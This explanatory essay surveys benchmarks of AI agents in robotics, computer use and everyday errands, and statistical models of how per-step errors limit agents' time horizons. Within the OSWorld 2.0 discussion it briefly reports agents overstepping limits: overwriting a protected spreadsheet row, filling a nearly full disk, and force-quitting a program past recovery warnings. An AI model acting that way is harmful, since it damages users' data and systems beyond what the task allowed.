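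Records of individual attempts make it possible to distinguish some failures of judgment from failures of control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to drive a robot to a stove. It judged from the camera images that the robot had arrived and kept it still for the last 105 steps, although the robot had not reached the required position. Kimi K3 declared a block-sweeping task finished with 139 steps left, then spent them moving an empty arm up and down. In both cases the robot did what the model commanded, but the model was wrong about the state of the world.

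Astra failed differently on two tasks where it knew the goal but could not control the motion well enough to reach it. In table tennis, it kept sending corrections for a humanoid robot's balance, but the robot still fell after 3.6 seconds. In the other task, it had to keep a pendulum upright while following a target. The pendulum's tip finished within 2.5 centimetres of the target, but it had strayed too far earlier and then held steady for only 0.57 seconds of the required one second.

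Many attempts involve both kinds of error. Kimi K3 knocked over a bottle it was supposed to pour from, then spent most of its remaining steps trying to pick it up with the same arm. Yang and colleagues chose such cases to show how failures happen, and did not count how often each kind occurred. Some failures have a third cause, a limit on steps that don't move the robot. Claude Opus 5.5 hit that limit partway through stacking blocks. Yang and colleagues had set the limit using records of Astra's attempts, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage.

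A better way to separate judgment from control is to change one and keep the other fixed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, did this at Anthropic with a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models directed the arm's movements themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then added a cursor that the model could place on the gripper's camera image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The arm and its commands did not change, so about a quarter of the attempts had been failing because the model didn't know where things were. The remaining failures could come from poor judgment or poor control.

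They also supplied the missing motor skill by pairing each language model with MolmoAct, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. All the models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm alone, but on the standard tasks they all did worse than MolmoAct without supervision. Mythos Preview's results suffered because it overrode good proposals too often, which is a failure of judgment. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

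Models also confused the camera image with the physical space when they steered a real four-legged robot through an office. Claude Opus 4.6 identified a small trash can to the left of the crosshair that marked the centre of the image, and judged it to be out of the way. The can was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. None of the models completed a full loop of the office corridors, mostly because they missed turnings or lost track of where they were.

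*Butter-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real-world settings, compares models with people using the same robot and controls, which neither of these studies does. The task is to deliver butter to someone in a household, split into five parts. The model doesn't have to control any motors. It can take photographs, read a map with a grid, send the robot to a point on the map and exchange messages with people. For the human baseline, people at a computer steered the robot through the same interface. According to the company's own account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the models performed very poorly and people generally outclassed them. Clumsy hardware cannot explain the difference, since both used the same robot and commands.

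### The two-minute horizon for making coffee

About nine months after METR published its 2025 paper, Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors, listed the limits of the time-horizon measure in a note for METR. He wrote that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and as an example he put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

The figure probably comes from a comment on philh's blog post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, and no robot was involved. Phil acted as the model's body. He stood inside the front door of his London flat, sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 a photograph and followed its instructions, sending new photographs as he went. A person can already walk, open cupboards and pour water, so this setup tests only the model's perception and judgment, not its control of a robot.

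Claude sent Phil to the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom before it found the kitchen. There it mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle, a blue Thermos mug for a French press and a jar of cocoa for instant coffee. It never asked for a view of the whole room, so it never saw the counter where the real kettle stood. Phil boiled water in the saucepan and got his coffee with some help.

The commenter counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without that help, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. If such mistakes occur at a constant rate of three per seven minutes of human work, the probability of getting through t minutes without one is

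p = exp(−3t/7)

This falls to one half at t = (7/3) × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes, which Kwa apparently rounded to two. With only three mistakes in the data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to eight minutes.

That interval covers only chance variation in the number of mistakes. The seven minutes are a guess, and someone else might have counted two mistakes or five. The estimate rests on one attempt in one flat, and nobody tried the task with a person giving the instructions. One commenter, who gives remote support for industrial equipment, thought a moderately skilled person would beat Claude by less than one might expect. The calculation is far too rough to compare models or measure a trend, but it does show that this model's horizon for the task was minutes, since a horizon of 20 minutes would produce three mistakes in seven minutes only about 0.2% of the time.

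Readers who later tried the experiment in their own homes got mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in the same apartment. GPT-5.5 guided another reader to a cup of coffee in six minutes with one doubtful step, but the kitchen was next to the entrance, so the model didn't have to find it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly for a third reader. One of them repeatedly told him to press the wrong button to turn on his espresso machine, then suggested he report the machine to its owner as broken.

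## Reading a screen and correcting small mistakes

A computer-use agent operates a desktop much as Claude guided Phil around his flat, with software in Phil's place. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click or some text to type, and the software performs the action and sends another screenshot. Most slips show up on the next screen, so a competent user can correct them within seconds.

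### One turn of the loop

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a typical task in *OSWorld*, its review of a popular computer-use test. A slideshow is open, and the user wants the last two slides duplicated. A person can do this in a handful of clicks. For each click, an agent goes through several stages, which *OSWorld-Human* (2025), by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, timed separately. The agent retrieves any information it needs and plans a step, such as selecting the second-to-last slide. It then works out the slide's screen coordinates. The software clicks there and takes a new screenshot, and the agent checks whether the step worked.

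The loop can break in four places. The coordinates can be wrong, so that the click lands on a neighbouring slide or on nothing. The screen can change while the model is deciding, for example because a dialog opens, so that the model clicks on something no longer there. The agent can continue without checking that a click worked. And if it notices that it has selected the wrong slide, it still has to undo the selection before going on.

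Each turn is slow by human standards. *OSWorld-Human* attributes 75% to 94% of an agent's total time to planning and reflection, which both require calls to a language model. These calls get slower as a task takes more steps. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took one agent 12 minutes, while a person with basic computer experience should need less than 30 seconds. Slowness doesn't lower an agent's time horizon, but a slow agent acts on outdated information when the screen changes by itself.

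Agents don't always have to work from pixels. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, the operating system can also supply an accessibility tree, a text list, originally meant for screen readers, of the buttons and fields on the screen. Many agents can also write code that changes a file directly instead of using the mouse.

### OSWorld and the human rate

The test in the slideshow example is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It has 369 tasks on a working Linux desktop with a browser, an office suite, an image editor and other common programs. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the files and settings are correct. According to the *OSWorld* website, testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some results cover only 361.

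For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. The students succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 111.94 seconds. Many tasks took 15 minutes or more. On WebArena, an older set of website-only tasks, people succeeded on 88% of the tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds.

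The best model in the 2024 study completed 12.24% of the tasks. More than 75% of the 550 failures the researchers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. In many cases the model had chosen the right button but missed it.

Scores have since risen a great deal. The table combines figures from Abhyankar and colleagues with one from *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), which introduced a test of whether models understand changes on a screen, and one from *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which introduced a much harder successor to OSWorld.

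| Date | Solver | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Computer science students | 72.4% | *OSWorld* |
| 2024 | Best model in the first study | 12.2% | *Desktop-Delta Bench* |
| Early 2025 | Agent S2 | 41.4% | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| 2025 | GTA-1 | 48.6% | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, on OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| July 2026 | Leading agents, on OSWorld-Verified | above 85% | *Desktop-Delta Bench* |

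Agent S2 and GTA-1, both from 2025, locate the target in a separate stage from planning. Agent S2 also reviews each step, and GTA-1 adds a judge to the loop. Much of the early progress came from models trained specifically to find things on a screen.

By July 2026, agents had passed the students' rate. They did so sometime after 2025, when the company Simular claimed 62.6% for its Agent S3, still about ten points below the students.

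The students attempted the original tasks, while the 2026 agents attempted a repaired set called OSWorld-Verified, so their scores are not strictly comparable. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, found many faults in the original, including tasks that failed to set up properly. Other tasks were ambiguous, such as an instruction to make a background purple, which could mean light or dark purple, or one to fill "all blank cells" that didn't specify which part of the sheet. These faults may have caused some of the students' failures, in which case people would score higher than 72% on the repaired tasks.

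A high score also doesn't prove that an agent reads the screen well. According to Epoch AI, most tasks need fewer than ten actions, success often depends on guessing what an ambiguous instruction means, and many tasks don't require a graphical interface. For example, an agent that can edit the slideshow file with a script doesn't have to find the second-to-last slide on the screen. Epoch AI also warns that the benchmark changes over time, which makes older and newer scores hard to compare.

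For a task that takes a person 112 seconds, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should succeed 99.4% of the time, or fail about once in 175 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fails about once in six. This is a real shortfall, but much less striking than the same model's result on ActiveVision, where it failed on 83 of 85 pictures. People failed more than a quarter of the original OSWorld tasks, so some of the model's failures are probably on tasks that are difficult or ambiguous for people too. METR bases task lengths only on successful attempts, and it has estimated a separate horizon for computer use. The 112 seconds is also a median over tasks whose lengths vary widely.

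### Lapses inside long tasks

Pop-up windows used to be a standard example of a trivial obstacle that could stop an agent. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where agents got stuck on a pop-up that a person would close with one click.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has a harder version of this obstacle. In one task, the agent must book travel on a website where a promotional pop-up keeps moving. The agent correctly finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. The next screenshot shows the new position, and the agent can miss again for the same reason. A person sees the button move and follows it with the mouse. The agent sees only still pictures, separated by the time the model takes to decide and a three-second pause that the test software adds after each action.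 *OSWORLD 2.0* classes this as a timing failure, since the model has understood the page.

The whole task takes much longer than the step where the lapse occurs. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. The annotators who worked through the tasks estimated the human times. In a typical task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, find an employee number in an old report, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

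Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original study, completing 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. With partial credit for intermediate goals, which average 27 per task, the three agents scored 54.8%, 48.9% and 49.5%, respectively. OpenAI later reported a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This score is comparable to Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%, and doesn't show how many tasks Astra completed.

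Some agents fail because they don't notice new information. In a purchasing task, a chat message cancels an earlier rule while the agent is working on a request, and a later message corrects the budget and changes which vendors are allowed. The agents tended to keep to their existing plan. Claude Opus 4.7 missed one colleague's approval of a software purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows.

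Some agents notice a problem and go ahead anyway. One agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk. In an expense-claim task, an agent read the rules on account codes and checked the bank charges, but submitted a report that could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Agents can also react crudely to obstacles. One agent responded to an unexpected prompt by repeatedly force-quitting the office program and ignoring its warnings about recovering the document.

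The researchers classified the agents' activity in windows of five steps. Correcting mistakes, which they labeled recovery and repair, made up less than 7% of activity for every model, while waiting accounted for 13.9% of all actions. The agents failed to complete about four in five tasks or more, so the low share does not mean that they rarely made mistakes.

The two scores suggest that either an early slip often spoils much of the later work, or the agents lack larger skills as well. If each slip made an agent miss only one of a task's 27 intermediate goals, and slips were independent, completing 20.6% of tasks would require a success rate of about 94% on each goal, since 0.94 to the power of 27 is roughly 0.2. Partial credit would then also be about 94%, but Claude Opus 4.8's was 54.8%.

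Both explanations have some support. An agent that misses a change in budget will get every later purchase wrong. But in an engineering task, agents rebuilding a support bracket from a technical drawing produced plausible models with the wrong geometry even after repeated repairs, which is more than a brief lapse. Moving pop-ups and late messages can't explain most of the failures, because only six of the 108 tasks involve an interface that keeps changing, and only ten involve new information that arrives during the work. The account of how agents fail is based on selected records, so it doesn't give the share of failures due to each cause.

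OSWorld 2.0 also addresses the claim that, outside software, how long a task takes people does not predict how hard it is for AI. It compares human times with the agents' average partial credit and concludes that METR's findings transfer only partially to computer use. Among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. The paper attributes this to requirements such as fast reactions or checking an edited video by eye, which can make even a short task difficult for an agent.

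These percentages are based on very few tasks. Together with the figures for the longer groups, they imply that only nine of the 108 tasks took less than 30 minutes, and that one of these was easy for the agents and four were hard. Length predicts difficulty fairly well over the whole range. The share of tasks that were hard for agents rises from 44.4% for those under 30 minutes to 57.4% for those between 30 minutes and two hours, and to 76.3% for longer ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest.

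If we assume that the shorter tasks take about half an hour, compared with about two and a half hours for the 137-to-163-minute group, that fall corresponds to a slope of at least 0.4, not far below the 0.6 for software. So OSWorld 2.0 shows that long computer tasks can be much harder for agents than software tasks of the same length, but it does not show that length stops affecting difficulty.

### Missing the effect of an action

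Long office tasks make it hard to tell whether an agent failed to see a change or saw it and didn't respond. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with much simpler tasks. It has 17 environments, including mazes, jigsaws, sliding blocks and simulated robot arms. At each step, the model sees a picture, chooses an action such as moving forward or swapping two pieces, and gets a new picture with a short text description of the result, such as that it has hit a wall. Each environment allows between 20 and 30 steps, which is enough for a solver program to complete the puzzles.

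Gemini 3 Pro was the best of 12 models, with a success rate of 46.6% on the easy settings and 26.0% on the hard ones. These models date from 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The results include no human scores or times for comparison, but a person would probably solve a small maze in well under a minute.

The models often failed to use feedback given in plain words. They kept moving into a wall after being told they had hit it, repeated illegal moves, and returned to places they had already explored. Some stopped before reaching the goal, or kept turning an object by the same angle when it needed a smaller adjustment. Wang and colleagues found these patterns by having another model, GPT-4.1, read the records and group the failures, so the patterns are better evidence that such errors recur than of how common they are.

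In one experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the text feedback from four of the tasks, leaving only the pictures. A person can see that a move has failed because the view hasn't changed. All four models in the experiment did worse on average without the text. They are therefore poor at seeing that an action has had no effect, and they also don't always act on that information when they get it in words.

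Another experiment replaced the pictures with text drawings made of letters and symbols. GPT-5's success rate rose in most of the four tasks, often tripling or quadrupling, which suggests that its main difficulty was reading the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. Every model did worse on the text version of a puzzle with equations made of matchsticks, probably because the text distorted the digits.

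Giving a model a longer record of its own actions did not reliably help. Across four tasks, performance generally improved as the model could see more past turns, up to about four, but fell when it could see the full history. Old pictures of a changing scene are partly misleading because they show where things used to be. This may be one reason an agent acts on a stale screen even when nothing moves by itself. The effect varied between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of a longer history in flat mazes, and GPT-5 did so when it had to work out how far each command would move a matchstick.

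VisGym shows the model a new picture whether or not it asks for one, but in many office tasks an agent has to decide to look. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks that combine documents, images, audio and video, such as designing a presentation or answering a customer's enquiry. The agents could use up to 324 tools, including some that turn a slideshow or spreadsheet into an image so that the agent can inspect the result. A task counts as solved only if the agent's work meets every requirement.

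The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 41.0% of the tasks, while people solved 94.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon on software tasks, solved 32.0%. Liu and colleagues don't give completion times with the human score, so it shows that people can do the tasks, but not that they can do them quickly. Designing a presentation could easily take an hour.

Agents often made a plausible edit and submitted it without looking at the finished page. One produced a slideshow with overlapping elements, which it would have seen if it had viewed the slides as images. Others checked only the file's metadata, such as its size or format. At least some of the instructions explicitly required agents to check the result. In a task to design a welcome presentation for a hotel, the rules required the agent to check that the layout was consistent after finishing and to adjust it if necessary.

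Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70% of the easy creation tasks, 40% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Liu and colleagues think missing checks are a direct cause of the low scores on the hardest tasks. However, errors in choosing tools and filling in their settings were more common, and stronger models also misread images and videos. A check only helps if the agent can see what is wrong, and ActiveVision's agents missed errors in the output of their own vision code. TOBench didn't test agents that had to look at their work before submitting it, so its results don't show how many failures checking would have prevented.

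### Overlooked details in everyday errands

An agent can overlook something important even when its task doesn't involve reading a screen. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 errands, such as choosing a restaurant, replying to a clinic or reconciling charges. They derived the errands from more than ten million requests people had made to AI assistants. The agents work through a command line and connections to simulated applications. Each task comes with a realistic collection of emails, calendar entries, receipts and saved web pages, typically 188 files, some out of date.

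GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. Each model ran in up to five harnesses (the software that controls what a model sees and can do), but the choice of harness changed the average score by only about two points. The errors therefore seem to depend more on the model than on the harness, although a few models did much worse in one particular harness.

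The best example of an overlooked detail is a task where the agent writes a short text note about the user's plans. The plan must cover a child's school pick-up between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m., with a backup arranged in time, and the user should not take a work call if the pick-up is still unresolved. Of 531 attempts across all the models, 422 (79.5%) failed this requirement. Answers that don't mention the pick-up fail automatically, so the figure includes both agents that forgot it and agents that planned for it inadequately. In another task, involving freight invoices, 214 of 531 answers (40.3%) recommended an incorrect payment. Some would have paid a bill twice, while others had the wrong total or included charges from the wrong month.

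An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded these answers, and it may have been too strict. When people regraded a sample of its decisions on safety requirements, the category that includes the school pick-up, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. If the judge was wrong equally often about the pick-up, about 250 of the 531 attempts would still be failures. This estimate is imprecise because people regraded only 17 failures, but the judge would have to be wrong far more often to account for the result.

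The overall pass rates understate what the agents can do, because an agent fails the whole task if it leaves out one detail. In the restaurant task, the agent has to find a place that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it is booked for a private party, and another restaurant has two branches that are easy to confuse. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because the user had asked them to name the files behind their decision and they didn't. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's overall score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

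Many of the failures are also intermittent. Astra passed at least one of three identical attempts on 75.1% of tasks but all three on only 48.8%, so on about a quarter of tasks it succeeded sometimes but not reliably. Some of this variation comes from the judge. When it graded the same 40 answers repeatedly, it gave six of them both passes and fails.

The errands look short, and agents in the fastest harness took a median of 1.3 minutes per attempt, but Koc and colleagues report neither human times nor a human success rate. Someone who already knows about the school pick-up would remember it in a moment, but a stranger who had to find it among nearly 200 files could take much longer and might also miss it. METR's task lengths are based on how long a competent newcomer would take, so a fair human time for these errands would be how long the stranger takes.

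## How an agent can fail short tasks and still finish long ones

A job that takes a person twelve hours consists of short steps, many of which take less than a minute. An agent that failed short steps of every kind could never finish such a job. So if an agent does finish long jobs, either the steps it fails are rare in those jobs, or it can avoid or recover from them. A simple model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, shows how rare those steps would have to be.

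### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the model after METR published its first results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a task as a series of subtasks that must all succeed. The agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time, and one failure ruins the attempt. Its probability of completing a task of length t is then

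p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so the horizon is the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether one thinks of an hour's work as six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

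ActiveVision's pictures took people 33.6 seconds each on average, and twelve hours contains about 1,286 steps of that length. If an agent completes half of its 12-hour tasks, its success rate s on each step must satisfy

s^1286 = 0.5

which gives s = 99.946%, or one failure in about 1,860 steps. This is stricter than the 99.8% that METR's logistic curve predicts for a separate task of about the same length. If an agent had to complete 1,286 independent steps at 99.8% each, it would get through all of them only 7% or 8% of the time.

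If three unavoidable steps involved pictures like ActiveVision's, and the agent got 10.6% of them right, as GPT-5.5 did without tools, it would get all three right 0.12% of the time (0.106³). Since it completes the rest of the task about half the time, its overall success rate would be about 0.06%. Even with the 50.6% accuracy that the Claude Fable 5 agent reached by writing its own vision code, the overall rate would be only 6.5%.

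A single unavoidable step of this kind limits an agent's success rate on a task to 10.6%. Even an agent that made no other mistakes could have a 12-hour horizon only if at most 56% of 12-hour tasks contained such a step (1 − 0.894 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5).

### How agents get round the steps they fail

METR's tasks seldom require such steps. According to Kwa and colleagues, an agent can solve every HCAST task by editing text through a command shell, without a mouse. Most HCAST tasks don't involve images, because current AI systems are better with text. The files and programs also typically change only when the agent changes them, so an agent that takes a minute to decide still acts on current information.

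Agents doing real software work can get around visual tasks in similar ways. To find where a curve peaks, a person may look at a chart, but an agent can search the underlying numbers for the largest value. If only a picture exists, the agent can try to analyse it with code. ActiveVision's agents did this slowly and often failed, but a success counts towards an agent's time horizon even if it is slow.

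Software also reveals many mistakes without anyone having to look for them. In one METR task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface, and the instructions mentioned a file on the computer that documented it. Even the agents that succeeded typically began by guessing the interface's addresses and opened the documentation only after a request had failed. Checking the file first would take a person a moment. The agents skipped that step, but they could see from the error message that their guess was wrong and send another request.

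Few of METR's tasks have a penalty for a single mistake, so an agent can often try again. Kwa and colleagues describe a debugging task in which an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong place. Several attempts to correct the file with a command-line editing tool produced indentation errors and duplicate functions, but the model then rewrote the whole file and succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, misplaced a backslash on the same task and never managed to fix it.

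A small sample of failed attempts suggests that agents became less likely to repeat an unsuccessful action. GPT-4 did so in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a later model, did so in two of 32. The comparison is rough because o1 could do more tasks and so failed on harder ones.

### Mistakes that an agent can catch

In Ord's model, the first mistake ends the attempt. To allow for recovery, let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and c the share of mistakes that the agent both notices and repairs. Only the rest do lasting damage, so the probability of completing n steps is

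p = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, which is about 13 mistakes in a 12-hour task. The table shows how its results depend on recovery, assuming repairs take no time and cause no new mistakes.

| Mistakes noticed and repaired | Success on a 12-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002% | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 28% | 6.5 hours |
| 95% | 53% | 13 hours |
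| 99% | 88% | 65 hours |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row, but repairing 95% of them makes its horizon 20 times as long. A mistake can therefore do less harm in a long task than in a short one. In a programming task, tests may expose a wrong step ten minutes later, in time to fix it. A standalone question about a picture usually comes with no test, so a wrong first answer goes uncorrected.

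To recover from a mistake, an agent must notice it and repair it. An agent that notices none of its mistakes therefore has c = 0, however good it is at repairs. Suppose an agent answers a picture question correctly 10.6% of the time. With independent attempts and a program that reliably checks each answer, it would have an 89% chance of finding the correct answer within 20 attempts. Without the program, it would have no good way to choose between its answers. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that mistakes a shadow for a gap in a hedge may well do so again.

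If the agent checks its work with the same faulty perception, c may stay close to zero. This happened with the maze agent, which painted its wrong route over the picture and then approved it. A bad check can even do harm, as when Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer about the falling light bulb after measuring the photograph.

Missing feedback is a problem in text too, though newer models cope with it better. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they tested often struggled to tell whether a solution was right when they had no tests or answer checker. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", involved guessing a hidden mathematical function while using queries sparingly. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one version of the symbolic regression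 task, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in 83% of attempts.

### Why human time misjudges sight and movement

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

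Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and large, highly developed regions of the human brain handle these skills. Abstract reasoning is recent by comparison, and people are not especially good at it. It feels difficult because the brain has little specialised machinery for it, not necessarily because it requires more computation.

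If Moravec was right, the time a person takes measures different things in different tasks. People write software slowly and deliberately, so a program that takes twice as long probably involves more steps and decisions. A person looking at the hedge maze tells shadows from gaps without noticeable effort. The few seconds this takes are a poor measure of how much processing it requires, and a worse one of how hard it is for a machine that learned mostly from text and pictures.

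Human time can also overstate how hard a task is for AI. Ord points out that AI systems can quickly do rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time, yet fail some simple problems of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that people solve very quickly. He concludes that human time alone can't account for all improvements in AI.

The paradox is too broad to predict which visual tasks are difficult. Current models recognise everyday objects in photographs, which was a hard problem in 1988, and GPT-6 Astra matches people on questions about spatial relations in flat images. Evolution may not be the only reason for the remaining gap. Models learn from what people have recorded, which includes vast amounts of code and argument but rarely how someone follows a rope with their eyes. Under either explanation, a few seconds of looking may be harder for a model than a few minutes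 of programming, so the failures described here can't be used to choose between them.

### Where the hazard model falls short

People don't fit the constant-hazard model well. METR's paid professionals succeeded on about half of tasks that take 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but his model squares the success rate each time the length doubles, which gives 0.4%.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that averaging over people of different ability would produce a similar curve, even if each person had a constant hazard.

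Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds an exponent κ to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and took the difference as a sign that people correct errors better. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he now expects agents to do worse than his original model predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon, and better on longer ones.

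However, a curve of this shape can appear even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce it. Zhao also analyzed METR's records of repeated attempts at the same task, which provide more information, and found no good evidence for any model that the hazard falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the records suggested a rising hazard, as would be expected if errors compound. This result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and it is weaker in METR's newer release. The same pattern would appear if tasks' difficulty for AI grew faster than the time they take people. To distinguish this explanation from compounding errors, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

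The records also show that failures are not independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when an agent attempted the same METR task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So 99.946% per step is an average that may not describe any particular task. The tasks an agent always fails may be the ones with a step it can neither do nor avoid, but METR's scores can't confirm this because they record only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

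In some domains, longer tasks don't even have more steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that the length of a video hardly predicts whether a model answers a question about it correctly. METR suspects this is because a question about an hour-long video may require combining no more pieces of information than one about a short clip, in which case the model has no more chances to fail on the longer video.

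METR uses a logistic curve, which doesn't assume that tasks are chains of steps. METR notes that it is the standard choice in item response theory, the statistical theory behind many exams. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another way to understand it. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the winner of a contest from the strengths of the two players. If the agent's strength is its horizon h and the task's strength is its length t, the agent wins with probability

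p = h / (h + t)

This is METR's curve with a slope of 0.69, close to the measured value. In this model, an agent fails a long task because the task as a whole is harder, not because the agent gets one step wrong among many.

The logistic and Weibull curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven of 14 models. When METR tested how well various curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, with the Weibull close behind. The choice matters for work that needs high reliability, since Ord reports that the Weibull makes the 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. It matters much less for the failures on pictures, because the predicted success rates are all far above 10.6%. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the predicted rate on a 33.6-second task is 99.95% with a constant hazard,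 99.8% with METR's logistic curve, and 99.1% with a Weibull curve whose κ is 0.6.

Failures on very short tasks can raise an agent's 50% time horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures force a shallower slope, and a shallower curve can reach 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, which is its best-known score, fell from 12 hours to nine.

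## Time horizons measured outside software

Almost all the horizons above come from METR's own tasks, in which an agent can usually work in text and find out when something has gone wrong. In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares those tasks with others ranging from mathematics contests to driving. The paper uses nine existing benchmarks for which many leading models had public scores and someone could at least estimate how long the tasks take people. METR ran very few new experiments.

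### From a public score to a horizon

To fit its usual curve, METR needs to know which tasks an agent passed. Public leaderboards often give only one percentage for a whole benchmark, and some benchmarks are multiple-choice, so guessing earns points. METR therefore added a term c for the probability of guessing correctly:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The chance of guessing correctly, c, is a quarter for questions with four options and zero for free answers. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. A single total score can't determine both, so when a benchmark had only a total, METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the actual score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor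 of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

METR also corrected for tasks that people often fail. If people take time t and a share s of them succeed, the task counts as t/s long, which is the average total time if people try one after another until someone succeeds. On OSWorld, where the students succeeded 72.36% of the time, a 112-second task counts as 155 seconds. METR did not correct its own software tasks this way, because many people failed those for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lack of expertise. Leaving out the correction may make software horizons look somewhat short next to the others.

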